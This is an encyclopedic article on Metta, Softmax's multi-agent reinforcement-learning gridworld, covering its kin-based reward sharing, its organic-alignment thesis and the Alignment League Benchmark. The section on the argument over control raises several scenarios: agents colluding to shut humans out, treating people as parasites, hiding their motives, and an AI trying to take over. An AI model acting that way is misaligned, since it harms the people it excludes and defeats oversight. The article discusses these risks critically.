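# Metta: Softmax's multi-agent reinforcement learning environment and research platform

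## Before Softmax: David Bloomin's idea of agents that share rewards as kin do

Metta is an open-source research project about how cooperation arises among AI agents. It consists of a simulated world where many agents learn side by side, and the code for training, testing and watching them. The software engineer David Bloomin began it under the name Metta Learning (*metta* is the Pali word for loving-kindness). In 2025 it became the research platform of Softmax, a company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with people's interests.

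Agents in Metta learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, some of which earn a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to favor the actions that earned more. An agent's policy is the program or trained network that picks its actions based on what it observes. Metta's world is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which agents move and act in discrete steps. An episode is one complete run of a game.

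An agent that learns alone usually has an environment that stays the same, but when several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, which keeps changing as they learn. Carrying resources home by the shortest route may work well until another agent learns to wait along it. In OpenAI's *Neural MMO*, an earlier environment of this type, agents learned together in a world that never reset, so they had to keep adapting their strategies. Such constant change makes training harder, because the best policy today may be a poor one later, but Bloomin wanted to make use of it.

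### The talk and the first code

The Foresight Institute's profile of David Bloomin says he has more than 20 years of experience in software engineering, including work on large infrastructure and AI projects at Google, Facebook and Asana in their early days. He also co-founded the Plurality Institute, which supports research on collective intelligence.

In a talk at Foresight, *Metta Learning – Love Is All You Need*, Bloomin proposed training agents that share rewards, on the model of kin selection, the evolutionary explanation of why animals help their relatives. Bloomin argued that such agents might become both generally intelligent and cooperative. Foresight's recording is undated, so the talk may have come before or after the first code. A recording of a second talk, *Metta Learning @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, is dated 3 March 2025.

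The code was in use by 20 March 2024, when someone using the account daveey started a training run from that account's GitHub repository, "metta", and then put the results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The run continued from a saved policy, so the work must have begun earlier. The environment was then called PowerGrid and ran on Griddly, an existing gridworld engine. By June it had become MettaGrid, and by 22 November 2024 version 0.0.2 of a package named *mettagrid* was on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

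### The argument for kinship

The project, named Metta AI on GitHub, set out the reasoning in an early README, the repository's introductory document. Its premise is that agents become only as capable as their environment rewards them for being. An agent that has mastered a maze has nothing more to learn from it. On this view, general intelligence requires an environment in which a little more intelligence always earns a little more reward.

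Rivals can supply some of that, because they make the game harder as they improve. But Metta AI argues that learning often stalls in purely competitive games because they reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

This is probably the weakest step. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, point out that self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, has reached superhuman strength at backgammon, Go, chess and StarCraft II, all of them purely competitive. Games that involve cooperation also have equilibria, and agents can get stuck in those too. The examples are still consistent with a narrower complaint, that competition produces great skill at a single game.

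Metta's proposed remedy is to give every pair of agents a kinship score, which sets how much of one agent's reward counts for the other. An agent should then learn to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers, possibly all in the same episode. Metta AI expected this to make more kinds of behaviour possible and to "smooth" the space between them. Its reasoning was presumably that partial alliances leave room for small changes of strategy, whereas in an all-out contest any departure from the equilibrium would hurt the agent that made it.

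From there the curriculum is meant to run by itself. Once agents know the grid well, the other agents are the hardest thing left to predict, so Bloomin expected learning to shift from the simulated environment to the other agents' minds. Each time one agent improves, the others face a new problem at roughly their own level.

The hypothesis contains two claims that need separate evidence, because agents could learn to help their relatives without becoming generally intelligent, or become very capable by learning to exploit strangers.

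### The heart-altar game

In the first game, agents harvest diamonds, convert them to energy at charger stations, and spend the energy at a "heart altar" to earn reward. Each agent sees only a limited number of squares around it. An attack freezes its target for a while and lets the attacker steal resources. A shield absorbs attacks but drains energy while it is up. According to the README, agents can also share energy or resources and leave markers to communicate.

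The March 2024 run had 100 agents on a 100-by-100 grid with 20 altars, 30 chargers and 200 generators (the objects that yield the raw resource), in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A charger gave 50 energy and an altar took 100, so an agent had to charge twice for each use of the altar. Attacks used between 5 and 40 energy and froze the victim for 5 to 100 steps. Walking and turning used no energy, although according to the README every action does. The README links to Metta AI's *baseline.v0.1.0* as the current version of the game, and that upload includes videos with 5, 20 and 100 agents.

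For kinship itself, Metta AI describes three schemes:

- random scores, with a number drawn from a distribution for each pair of agents;
- teams, whose members all have the same kinship to one another;
- hives, clans or families, which arrange agents into larger kin groups.

Metta AI also planned to add mate selection, in which agents could give something up to share future rewards with a chosen partner. Since a capable partner would be worth more, agents would have reason to advertise their ability and to detect when others exaggerated theirs. Metta AI hoped this competition in signalling would make agents more intelligent.

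Much less of this was running than the description suggests. The March 2024 settings include gathering, charging, altars, attacks, shields and a gift of 20 energy. They also include the number of families and the reward that family members share, but both are set to zero, so the agents in that run had no kin. In MettaGrid, the successor, the altar gave one unit of reward only to the agent that used it. Metta AI's *MettaGrid Environment*, the README for that engine, lists an action for transferring resources to a neighbour but marks it as not implemented, and it lists no action for leaving markers. Mate selection was still among the "future plans" in Metta AI's README of 2025. The family settings show that somebody had begun to build kinship into the code, but not that agents had learned anything from it.

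### Reward sharing and Hamilton's rule

The README explains reward sharing in words only. A plain way to formalise it is this:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ kᵢⱼ rⱼ, with kᵢᵢ = 1

Here rⱼ is the reward that agent j earns in the game, kᵢⱼ is the kinship score between i and j, and Rᵢ is the total reward that agent i trains on. An agent counts its own reward in full and everyone else's in proportion to kinship. The agents are selfish if every score between different agents is 0, and they all pursue the same total if every score is 1. A team game uses only those two values, 1 for team-mates and 0 for everyone else, whereas Metta's random scores could fall anywhere in between.

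Suppose agent A holds a resource that would earn A a reward of 10 if A kept it, but would earn agent B 16 if A gave it away, perhaps because B is standing next to an altar. If A gives it away, A receives 16k, where k is the kinship score between them. A therefore earns more reward by giving only if k exceeds 10/16 = 0.625. For example, giving would earn A only 8 at a kinship of 0.5, but 12 at 0.75.

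This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *r* is how closely the two are related. In the example, *c* is 10, *b* is 16 and the kinship score takes the place of *r*.

Now let B hold a resource of the same kind, worth 10 to B and 16 to A. Each agent can give or keep, and A's total depends on both choices:

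| Kinship | A gives, B gives | A gives, B keeps | A keeps, B gives | A keeps, B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 28 | 19.5 | 26 | 17.5 |

At kinship 0 this is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by keeping, whatever B does, yet both agents would be better off if both gave. At 0.3 the dilemma is milder but still there. At 0.75 it is gone, and A does better by giving, whatever B does. Metta AI's talk of "negotiation" among distant kin makes sense in the middle row. There, a single gift leaves A worse off but an exchange of gifts leaves both better off, so the agents need some way to make one gift depend on another, which the formula alone does not provide.

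Genes determine how related two animals are, and Hamilton's rule explains why helping evolves given that relatedness. In Metta, a designer picks the scores instead. If agents with a score of 0.75 learn to share, they have found the choice that earns them the most reward under that score, which is a test of the learning algorithm more than a discovery about cooperation. Picking good scores is also hard. Tilbury and Radke, in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, call it a "challenging, domain-dependent problem" and have each agent learn its own sharing settings with a second policy.

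### What independent experiments found

Other researchers had independently arrived at weighted reward sharing. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drew on sociology and neuroscience and defined the weights as an explicit social network. Rosseau and colleagues started from genetics, as Bloomin did. An early version of their work, *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, came out in 2022, two years before the first dated Metta run.

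In their 2025 paper, each agent has a genotype, a short string of numbers that stand for genes, and the relatedness of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. The reward formula is the one above, with this fraction as the kinship score. Two agents with the strings 1111 and 1110 have a relatedness of 3/4, and a prisoner's dilemma between them can turn into a game in which both cooperate, as in the bottom row of the table.

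One experiment used 64 agents, one for every possible string of six two-valued genes. Each agent played prisoner's dilemmas against all the others and against itself. It could not read its opponents' genes, but it could tell them apart and learned separately whether to cooperate with each one. The agents came to cooperate with opponents whose relatedness to them exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. At the ratio in the example above, 0.625, that would mean sharing at least four of the six genes. Without the shared reward, every agent defected. The result was the same whether the population started out as cooperators, defectors or a mixture.

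In a separate experiment, agents could not recognize one another, so each had to treat everyone alike. Rosseau and colleagues placed 64 agents in eight communities of eight genetically identical members and varied the number of links between communities. Cooperation was more common when agents mostly met their own kin and when the benefit was large relative to the cost. Some cooperation appeared even without the shared reward, so its effect here was more a matter of degree.

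The results are clean, but the agents optimised only each round's immediate payoff, and under that condition Hamilton's rule follows from the reward formula by simple algebra. The experiments confirm that simple learners arrive at the behaviour the rule predicts. They do not show what happens when the sharing stops. That matters a good deal if the aim is alignment, because outside the simulation an agent may not receive a share of its neighbour's reward.

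Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, had tested just that at OpenAI. Baker's method, RUSP, puts agents into random groups in every episode and draws new random sharing weights within each group. Each agent sees only a noisy reading of the weights and a measure of the noise, so it often can tell friend from foe only by watching what the other agent does. Baker then evaluated the agents in the original game, with all sharing switched off.

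In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfishly trained agents learned to always defect. Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with each other, and they defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They had learned to reciprocate, which is what was missing in the middle row of the table. The uncertainty mattered, since reciprocity never appeared when agents trained without noise in teams that shared nearly equally. If that carries over to Metta, the most promising of its three schemes would be random scores that agents can observe only imperfectly, and the least promising would be fixed teams with known kinship.

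Baker also found signs of alliances. In a five-player game in which agents earn reward by choosing each other as partners, selfish agents formed no pairs, while RUSP agents formed pairs that mostly lasted the whole episode. Oasis, a simulated physical world with three agents and food for two, was closer to Metta's game of energy and attacks. With enough uncertainty in training, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, a sign that the other two had cooperated to keep it from the food. Because this cooperation harmed the third agent, it is of limited use as a model of alignment.

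RUSP had clear limits. Agents trained from the start in a fixed team of two did better in Oasis than RUSP agents. A thousand rounds of training in Oasis took about 3.8 million episodes. Agents tracked one another's reputations imperfectly. Baker used small groups and did not regard RUSP as a "silver bullet". Still, RUSP is better evidence for Bloomin's approach than the inclusive-fitness experiments, because the cooperation continued after the shared reward that had produced it was removed.

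Neither study provides evidence about general intelligence. Rosseau and colleagues' learners chose between two actions, and once they had settled on a choice for each opponent they had nothing more to learn, which is the stall that kinship was supposed to prevent. Rosseau and colleagues hypothesised that a richer world would produce an arms race of ever better strategies. They planned to move to Neural MMO, with agents that reproduce, mutate and compete for limited food, but in the 2025 paper this is still future work. Baker used neural networks with memory and more complicated worlds, and was motivated partly by the idea that social life drives intelligence. But Baker measured whether agents reciprocated and formed teams in the kinds of games they had trained on, not whether they had become better at unfamiliar tasks.

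## 2025: Metta becomes Softmax's research platform

Softmax combined Bloomin's simulations with an idea from biology. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, started the company with Bloomin and Adam Goldstein. Goldstein had co-founded the travel site Hipmunk and then studied signalling between cells in Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University. According to Softmax's *Who we are*, Goldstein brought the biological thesis into the company's multi-agent research. He has since moved to the board.

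In December 2024, *Former Twitch CEO Emmett Shear has a new AI startup* (Gutelle, 2024) reported that Shear and Goldstein had founded a company called Stem AI, which was still in stealth after a $41 million seed round. This was probably Softmax under an earlier name, since Shear and Goldstein are two of Softmax's three founders. By spring 2025 Softmax had launched publicly, with ten people in San Francisco. The launch coverage quoted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* described it as part research lab and part "aspiring money maker". In an interview summarised in TBPN's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), Shear said the company had no business model yet and compared it to early drug research, which has to discover something before it can sell anything.

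Bloomin presumably brought Metta to Softmax. The date is unclear, but Metta AI's 2025 README has a separate installation option for Softmax employees.

### From small groups up to humans

Softmax set out its plan in April 2025 in a mission statement, *Align to flourish*. Its central idea is organic alignment, in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, without control from above. The model is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but both serve the organism, which is a new individual, not just a colony of cells.

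The plan repeats that step at larger and larger scales:

1. Train simple agents in game-like worlds until they can align with each other in small groups.
2. If that works, the groups form larger, more capable agents.
3. The collective behaviour of these larger agents becomes the training ground for agents that are more capable still, and that learn to align at a larger scale.
4. Repeat until the agents can enter into organic alignment with humans.

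Bloomin's kinship idea fits the second step. In an undated conversation, Thoughtforms Life's *Economics, deep learning, and basal cognition*, Bloomin said that two agents with exactly the same goal can count as one agent that has to learn to pass messages to itself. Agents that share 70% of their goals are partly blended. But a designer sets the kinship scores, while organic alignment requires agents to arrive at a common goal by learning.

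Softmax's mission statement did not give a test for when a group has become an agent. Shear described a possible one in July 2025, in Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*. Softmax had sponsored work on *Causal Emergence 2.0*, a theory paper on measuring how much each level of a system contributes to explaining its behaviour. For example, a person's behaviour might depend partly on biology, family and society, and the method gives each a share of the explanation, with the shares adding up to one. For Shear, several agents are a group to the degree that treating them as one makes their behaviour easier to predict. He said the method still required too much computation. It would also measure only how tightly a group holds together, so a gang of robbers would presumably pass the test as easily as a hospital.

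Softmax planned to use small, conventional reinforcement learners rather than language models. A training run is normally meant to converge, which means that the policy stops changing. According to TBPN's summary, Softmax wanted its agents to stay "converging but not converged", because agents that settle too early learn a task but not how to deal with each other. Bloomin had worried about this stall from the start. Shear also said that existing tools did not suit large populations of agents that learn while they act, so much of the early work went into infrastructure.

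### The argument over control

Most AI companies try to make their systems follow a user's intent or a set of written principles. Softmax calls this hierarchical alignment and considers it a trap, because it works only until the rules or the person at the top are wrong. Softmax argues that this becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter, which is also when control matters more. Shear gave Complex Systems two examples of how it fails. An AI that does whatever its user wants will help a terrorist make sarin, and an AI that follows fixed rules will meet situations in which the rules no longer make sense.

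Shear's alternative is an AI that understands itself as part of humanity and wants to stay part of it. Shear argued that most cells never become cancerous mainly because the cells themselves behave as if they cared about the body. On this view, the immune system, like the police, only catches the exceptions.

The argument is right that control has a weakness, but a group's shared goal can be wrong too. The biological evidence is also weaker than it looks. As *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* points out, evolution cannot design from the top down, so the fact that it never did is poor evidence that top-down design is worse.

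A more serious problem is that agents might align with each other and leave people out. One reader of *Alignment first, intelligence later*, an enthusiastic essay by a researcher whose work Softmax had funded, warned in a comment that organically aligned AIs could start to see humans as parasites on the greater whole. The reader could find nothing by Softmax that addressed this.

A year later Softmax conceded much of the point in *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay on its site. Agarwal acknowledged that cooperative life has also produced cancer, mass slavery and factory farming, and that groups of AI agents might get better at defecting and hiding their motives. Factory farming is the most relevant example, because the people who run it cooperate well with one another while harming animals. Two of Baker's agents had done something similar on a small scale when they kept a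 third from the food.

Softmax's replies to its critics mostly address other points. Another reader of *Alignment first, intelligence later* objected that training in simulations could not produce an AI that follows a specification. Someone from Softmax, apparently Shear, agreed completely and said this was intentional. They argued that any fixed specification of goodness is only a model and will fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that an obedient AI will eventually carry out a bad command. They said the only safe AI is one that sees itself as part of human civilization and endorses that on reflection. The reply describes Softmax's goal but does not explain why agents that learned to get along in a gridworld would reach it.

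Shear came closer to an answer in an exchange quoted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*. He said that scaling organic alignment requires both members that try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they fail, and that an AI that tries to take over everything has "already gone cancerous". The critic responded that an immune system helps only if defence can keep up with attack, and otherwise gives a false sense of security.

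Softmax describes its science as the claim that agents that stay aligned with each other are the same kind that stay aligned with us. The claim is unproven, and the parasite objection directly contradicts it. For it to hold, agents' cooperative habits would have to extend to newcomers who are slower than they are and may have little to offer them. Bloomin's account of kinship shows why that is uncertain. Bloomin told Thoughtforms Life that agents would learn to recognise kin by some marker, and that the marker could be changed arbitrarily after training. That might lead agents to accept people as kin, but they would also accept anybody who could fake the marker and reject anybody who lost it.

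*Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* also raises the worry that the research might be "mostly useful for capabilities". Softmax does not deny that capability is part of the plan, and its mission statement describes capabilities growth that "leads with organic alignment the whole way". Bloomin hoped to scale the agents' networks up to billions of parameters, the size of a language model. Softmax's answer to the worry is therefore that alignment will come first, which holds only if it can tell at each stage whether the agents are aligned before it makes them more capable.

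### How MettaGrid works

MettaGrid's core is written in C++ and has a Python interface, so researchers can set up games and train agents in Python. As in the heart-altar game, agents see only nearby squares, and a successful attack freezes the target and lets the attacker rob it.

Metta AI's README for version 0.12.1 describes agents that can turn, move forwards or backwards, use objects such as mines, and attack any of nine squares within range. An agent can carry 50 items by default. After each use, an object is unavailable for a time, so an agent has to wait or find another one. Attacks can also damage and eventually destroy buildings.

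Designers can draw a map by hand with text characters or have the engine generate one. The generator in Metta AI's later version 0.26.15 produces forests, deserts, caves, cities and mazes, and can mirror or rotate the pieces. New maps make it harder for agents to succeed by memorising a layout. Some earlier map patterns came from *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, an open-source fantasy game.

Researchers can also use MettaGrid with other training software through adapters, which translate its observations, actions and rewards into the form that software requires. MettaGrid has adapters for PufferLib, a library for fast reinforcement learning, and PettingZoo, a common interface for multi-agent environments. Metta's own training system uses the PufferLib format.

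### What a laser costs

The settings in the 0.12.1 README make a small economy:

| Item | Ingredients | Where agents make it | Reward value of holding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | None | Mine | 0.005 |
| Battery | 1 ore | Generator | 0.01 |
| Laser | 1 ore and 2 batteries | Lasery | None listed |

A laser takes one ore and two batteries, and each battery takes one ore, so a laser takes three ores in all. To make one, the agent gives up the held value of the ore and two batteries, which is 0.005 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.025. A shot uses up the laser. It freezes an unarmoured target and takes its whole inventory, but if the target has armour, the shot only destroys the armour. Robbing an unarmoured agent that holds three batteries, worth 0.03, would gain slightly more than the laser's ingredients were worth. If the same agent had armour, robbing it would take two lasers, whose ingredients are worth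 0.05, more than the batteries.

That calculation leaves out a limit. Both ore and batteries have the note "max 2" after their reward value. This seems more likely to mean that only the first two units of each resource count than that the reward from each resource stops at 2. The second reading fits a later line in the README, where resources earn reward "up to their max reward value". But an agent would need 400 ores or 200 batteries to reach that limit and can carry only 50 items, so the limit would never matter at the default settings.

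The two readings differ greatly in how much an agent can gain from robbery. If the reward stops at 2, a robber could come away with as many as 50 batteries, worth 0.5, or 20 times the value of the materials used to make the laser. If only two units count, an agent's inventory can be worth at most 0.03, for two ores and two batteries. An agent with the materials for a laser already has at least 0.025, so a successful robbery would leave it at most 0.005 better off than if it had done nothing. These figures assume that the inventories are held for the same length of time. It is unclear from the README whether an agent earns the reward once or at every step.

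According to an earlier Metta AI README, three batteries made a heart, which carried a high reward, so an agent could use three ores for either a heart or a weapon. The 0.12.1 list doesn't include hearts.

Metta AI also still marks the transfer action as not implemented, although the introduction to the same README mentions sharing. If this was accurate, agents could steal from each other but not give each other anything, even though the project was about cooperation. However, the README may have been out of date, since much of its text comes from the earlier README and it still describes an energy system alongside the ore and batteries.

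### Rules made of filters and mutations

By version 0.26.15, Softmax had rebuilt the engine so that most of a game's rules were settings instead of fixed code. Only agents and walls were still built in, and designers created everything else with handlers. A handler is a chain of conditions, called filters, followed by a chain of changes to the game's state, called mutations. The mutations take effect if all the filters pass.

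The old generator, for example, could become a handler that runs when an agent moves into it. Its filter would check that the agent has at least one ore, and its mutations would remove one ore and add one battery. A team's storage chest could use a mutation that moves an ore from the agent to the chest, and a filter that blocks outsiders by requiring the agent and the chest to share a tag. Other handlers act on everything near an object at each step, and scheduled events can change the world at set times.

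Transferring resources is now a standard mutation, so the engine supports it even if a particular game doesn't use it. The new design also suits Shear's aim of keeping agents from settling, because researchers can change what the agents have to learn without rewriting the C++ code.

Contact between agents depends partly on their "vibe", a label that each agent displays and others can observe. Changing it uses up the agent's action for that step but always succeeds. Attacking is no longer a separate action, and instead happens when one agent moves into another and the vibe matches the settings for that attack. The engine then compares the attacker's weapons with the target's armour, including any armour bonus from a vibe. A target with enough defensive resources spends them to block the attack. Otherwise, the target freezes and loses loot to the attacker.

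The README is ambiguous about whether the attacker's vibe or the target's has to match, and this matters for trust. If it is the attacker's, an agent has to show a hostile vibe before it can strike, which gives others a chance to get away. Otherwise, an attacker can approach looking harmless. Either way, agents have to learn from experience how far to rely on a vibe as a signal.

### Training and testing agents

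Softmax built tools around the engine for running experiments. The basic unit is a recipe, a short Python function that specifies what to train, in which environment and with which tests. The README in Metta AI's main repository documents two families of recipes. One trains agents to navigate, and the other puts them in an arena with other agents. A sample arena recipe uses four agents. Each family has its own evaluations, which researchers can run during training or afterwards to compare saved policies. Researchers can also replace Metta's standard neural network with their own.

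A viewer called Mettascope shows live and recorded episodes. A researcher can take control of one agent mid-game, for example to see how the others react when it stops cooperating. Mettascope first ran in a web browser, and a later version is a desktop program that comes with MettaGrid.

Metta AI's research agenda called for a wide set of tests, including maze solving, learning within an episode, cooperation and competition, but the documented commands cover only navigation and the arena. Navigation scores measure how well an agent finds its way around, which has little to do with alignment. The arena is more relevant, but depending on the rules, an agent could score well there by cooperating or by stealing from other agents.

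### Published results

Softmax does not seem to have published any results from training agents in this environment. The company's list of its own writing, *Essays and research*, had eight entries in November 2026, and judging by their titles, none reports a training experiment. Metta's READMEs and package pages contain no results, and web searches found no paper or technical report. The searches did not cover preprint servers or the logs of individual training runs, which may contain some results.

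If Softmax has presented early findings anywhere, it was probably in *Scaling Up Organic Alignment*, a talk of 28 July 2025. Softmax's *Media* page lists the talk as a technical overview of how the company uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation, but the listing includes no data or accompanying paper.

The closest thing to a written finding is a remark in *Alignment first, intelligence later* that Softmax's agents "organically tend to discover stable roles" and align towards a greater whole. The essay doesn't give the number of agents, the reward rule or a definition of a role. It also doesn't compare these agents with agents trained another way, and that kind of comparison is what made Baker's results informative. Agents could divide up the work just because two of them cannot use the same mine at once. The remark is encouraging, but it comes from a friend of the company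 and is weak evidence without these details.

There is a little evidence that people outside Softmax have used Metta. A group called ppsp-team copied the repository to make METTA-MAPS, which it describes as "MAPS Architecture on the METTA Grid". The copy still has Metta AI's README, which contains no explanation of MAPS and no results.

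## Late 2025 to spring 2026: a league that scores agents as teammates

Metta's documented tests covered navigation and an arena where agents could gain by stealing as well as by cooperating, so Softmax still had no direct measure of how well agents work together. It tried to create one with the Alignment League Benchmark (ALB), a tournament that ranked AI agents by how much they helped their teams. Anyone with a GitHub account could enter. A Python package called CoGames included the game and the tools for training, testing and submitting an agent.

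According to Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark*, the league was meant to measure "how good a teammate" an agent is as well as how smart it is. Softmax drew teams at random from a population of policies and looked at which policies made their teams do better. Since different people submitted the policies, an agent often played with partners it had never trained with.

Unfamiliar partners test an agent's teamwork, because agents that train together can learn habits that work only among themselves. For example, one author's agents might learn to always step to their left when they meet another agent in a narrow corridor, while another author's agents learn to always step to their right. Either habit works within its own group, but when the groups mix, the agents step into each other's way. AI researchers call the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners ad hoc teamwork. To solve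 it, an agent has to work out during the game what its partners are doing, or at least behave predictably enough that they can adapt to it.

This is relevant to a weak point in Softmax's argument for organic alignment, which depends on agents extending their cooperative habits to newcomers. ALB tested an easy case, because the newcomers were other programs playing for the same score.

### Making hearts on an asteroid

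The league's first game was Cogs vs Clips. A team of agents, the Cogs, works on an asteroid called Machina VII, where a rogue nanoswarm, the Clips, takes over their facilities. The Cogs have to produce and protect HEARTs, short for Holon Enabled Agent Replication Templates. (A holon is a whole that is also part of something larger, like a cell in a body.)

The README for an early version of Softmax's *CoGames* lists four raw materials: carbon, oxygen, germanium and silicon. Agents also have to manage their energy. The map has extractors, chargers, assemblers and chests, and each agent sees only part of it. The team shares one score, so an agent doesn't improve its ranking by making a heart that a teammate could have made sooner.

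Agents can communicate only by moving and by showing emotes, such as a heart, a pair of circling arrows or the number 100. Softmax intended them to learn shared conventions, some in training and some during the game. The emotes make the corridor problem worse, because one author's agents might show a heart to ask for materials while another's might show it to announce that a heart is ready. A newcomer would have to watch what happens next to learn which meaning applies.

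The first version was also hard to learn, because agents earned a reward only when they finished a heart. An untrained agent moves at random and will rarely bring every ingredient to the right station, so it gets almost no feedback. A later README for Softmax's *CoGames* listed easier variants for training. In "lonely_heart", a heart takes only one unit of energy and one of each of the four materials. "Heart_chorus" adds bonuses for gaining hearts and for carrying a varied inventory. Such bonuses speed up learning, but an agent might learn to keep a varied inventory even when its team needs the materials.

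### Holding territory with four roles

Softmax then rebuilt Cogs vs Clips as CogsGuard, a contest over territory. The Cogs capture and defend points on the map called junctions, while the automated Clips try to expand. Agents earn a reward at every step in proportion to the territory their side controls, so they get feedback much more often than in the heart game. A junction captured early also earns rewards for longer.

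An agent takes on a role by picking up equipment at a gear station. Version 0.5.4 of Softmax's *CoGames* has four roles:

| Role | Main job | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | Gathers resources and deposits them at controlled junctions | Aligners to capture junctions |
| Aligner | Captures neutral junctions, for 1 heart and 1 influence each | Miners for resources, Scramblers to clear enemy territory |
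| Scrambler | Disrupts enemy junctions, for 1 heart each | Aligners to capture what it has cleared |
| Scout | Presumably explores | Not stated |

A team of only Miners would collect resources but could never take a junction. A team of only Aligners would run out of supplies and would stop at the edge of enemy territory, because Aligners can capture only neutral junctions. A team of only Scramblers could push the Clips back but would hold no junctions. Turning an enemy junction into a friendly one takes both a Scrambler and an Aligner. This used 2 hearts and 1 influence in total, but by version 0.24.3 Softmax had dropped the influence requirement, leaving only the 2 hearts.

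Softmax concluded that no single role could succeed alone, but it doesn't quite follow that no single agent could. If an agent can change roles by visiting another gear station, it could mine for a while, then clear a junction, then capture it. A team would still be faster, but a quick agent that switched roles at the right moments might do well while paying little attention to its partners.

### From upload to the competition pool

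An entrant could write a policy by hand or train a neural network, and CoGames had a template for each. In version 0.5.4, a submission went through these steps:

1. The entrant logged in with GitHub and uploaded the policy as a bundle of code and any trained weights. By default, CoGames first checked that the bundle ran properly in isolation.
2. The policy entered a season of the league and joined its qualifying pool, where it played matches with other recent submissions and whatever else was in the pool.
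3. If it scored above a threshold, Softmax promoted it to the competition pool.
4. There it played with other policies that had qualified, and its results appeared on the season's leaderboard.

Earlier, Softmax had a single pool with no qualifying stage, and matched each new policy with both randomly chosen and designated partners. Designated partners can stay the same from month to month, which makes scores easier to compare.

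Later the format became more like a sports tournament. Version 0.24.3 of Softmax's *CoGames* describes "freeplay" seasons, which were always open and gave only indicative scores, and team tournaments, which limited entries. Team tournaments usually began with play-ins that eliminated some policies. Softmax then sampled the survivors into teams, had the teams play repeated matches, and removed the weaker teams or policies stage by stage. Repeated matches matter because a good policy can land in a bad team.

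### Value over replacement

In the first two formats, the league's main score was VORP, or Value Over Replacement Policy. The name presumably comes from baseball's Value Over Replacement Player. It is a simple subtraction:

VORP = average team score with the candidate − average team score without it

The teams without the candidate consist entirely of other policies from the pool. Suppose these teams average 40 points and teams with the candidate average 46. The candidate's VORP is then 46 − 40 = +6. If its teams had averaged 37 instead, its VORP would be −3, meaning they would have done better with another policy in its place.

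To interpret the +6, one has to know how many of the team's agents the candidate controls. The READMEs leave this open. CoGames had a command, "pickup", for estimating the value at home. It used four agents by default, but its description doesn't give the candidate's share. Another command, "run", split four agents evenly between two policies, so each controlled two. The league may have done the same or something else. With a team of four, the same +6 could mean any of the following:

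| Agents the candidate controls | Gain per agent | Strangers on the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

A candidate with one agent on the team works only with strangers. If it has two, each has a partner with the same policy, and the pair could use a private signal that the others don't understand. If it has all four, there are no strangers, and the score only compares a team of copies with a mixed team. Softmax's emphasis on random teams makes the last case unlikely, but the difference between one agent and two matters if the aim is to measure how agents treat outsiders.

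The same policy can also score very differently from one episode to the next because maps and partners vary. If team scores in the invented example typically varied by 20 points (one standard deviation), the average over *n* episodes would have a standard error of 20/√*n*. A difference of 6 points would reach twice the standard error only after about 45 episodes with the candidate, even if the average without it were known exactly. The "pickup" command ran one episode per scenario by default, which is enough for a quick check but far too few to rank two similar policies.

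### What a score of +6 can hide

A strong solo player and a good coordinator can get the same VORP. If four agents normally add 10 points each, their team scores 40. Replacing one with a solo player that adds 16 and has no effect on its partners raises the score to 46 (16 + 30). Replacing one with a coordinator that adds only 10 but helps each of its three partners go from 10 to 12 also raises it to 46 (10 + 36). Both agents have a VORP of +6, although Softmax said it wanted to measure how good a teammate an agent is, and most people would call the coordinator the better teammate.

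It would help to report the partners' contributions separately. This might be feasible in the heart game, for example by counting the materials each agent delivered. It would be harder in CogsGuard, where a Miner supplies the resources, a Scrambler clears the junction and an Aligner captures it, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit. The same dependence between roles makes CogsGuard a better test of cooperation.

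VORP also depends on which other agents are in the pool. An agent that always plays Aligner would be very valuable in a pool full of Miners, where teams otherwise capture nothing, and nearly useless in a pool that already has too many Aligners. A flexible agent that takes whichever role is missing would do reasonably well in both. This counts in VORP's favour as long as the pool is varied. But the league told newcomers to start by uploading a ready-made policy, which in at least one version was a script. If many newcomers did so, an entrant could have raised its VORP by learning to work with that one script.

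When policies' contributions simply add together, VORP can rank the policies in a pool but cannot show whether the pool as a whole has become better at cooperating. Suppose a pool has three policies that add 8, 10 and 12 points per agent, and each candidate controls one agent. The first replaces the other two's average of 11, so its VORP is −3. The second replaces an average of 10 and gets 0, and the third replaces an average of 9 and gets +3. If every policy became twice as productive, the scores would be −6, 0 and +6, which add up to zero just as before. To show whether cooperation had improved, Softmax would need to publish the team scores themselves, on the same maps over time.

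The tournament description in Softmax's later README no longer mentions VORP and says that each season had its own scoring rules. The "pickup" command still calculated VORP.

### The shared goal comes with the game

Even if VORP separated good teammates from good soloists, the problem that matters most for organic alignment would remain. Organic alignment is about how individuals come to have a common goal, but the game gives agents one from the start because every agent on a team gets the same score.

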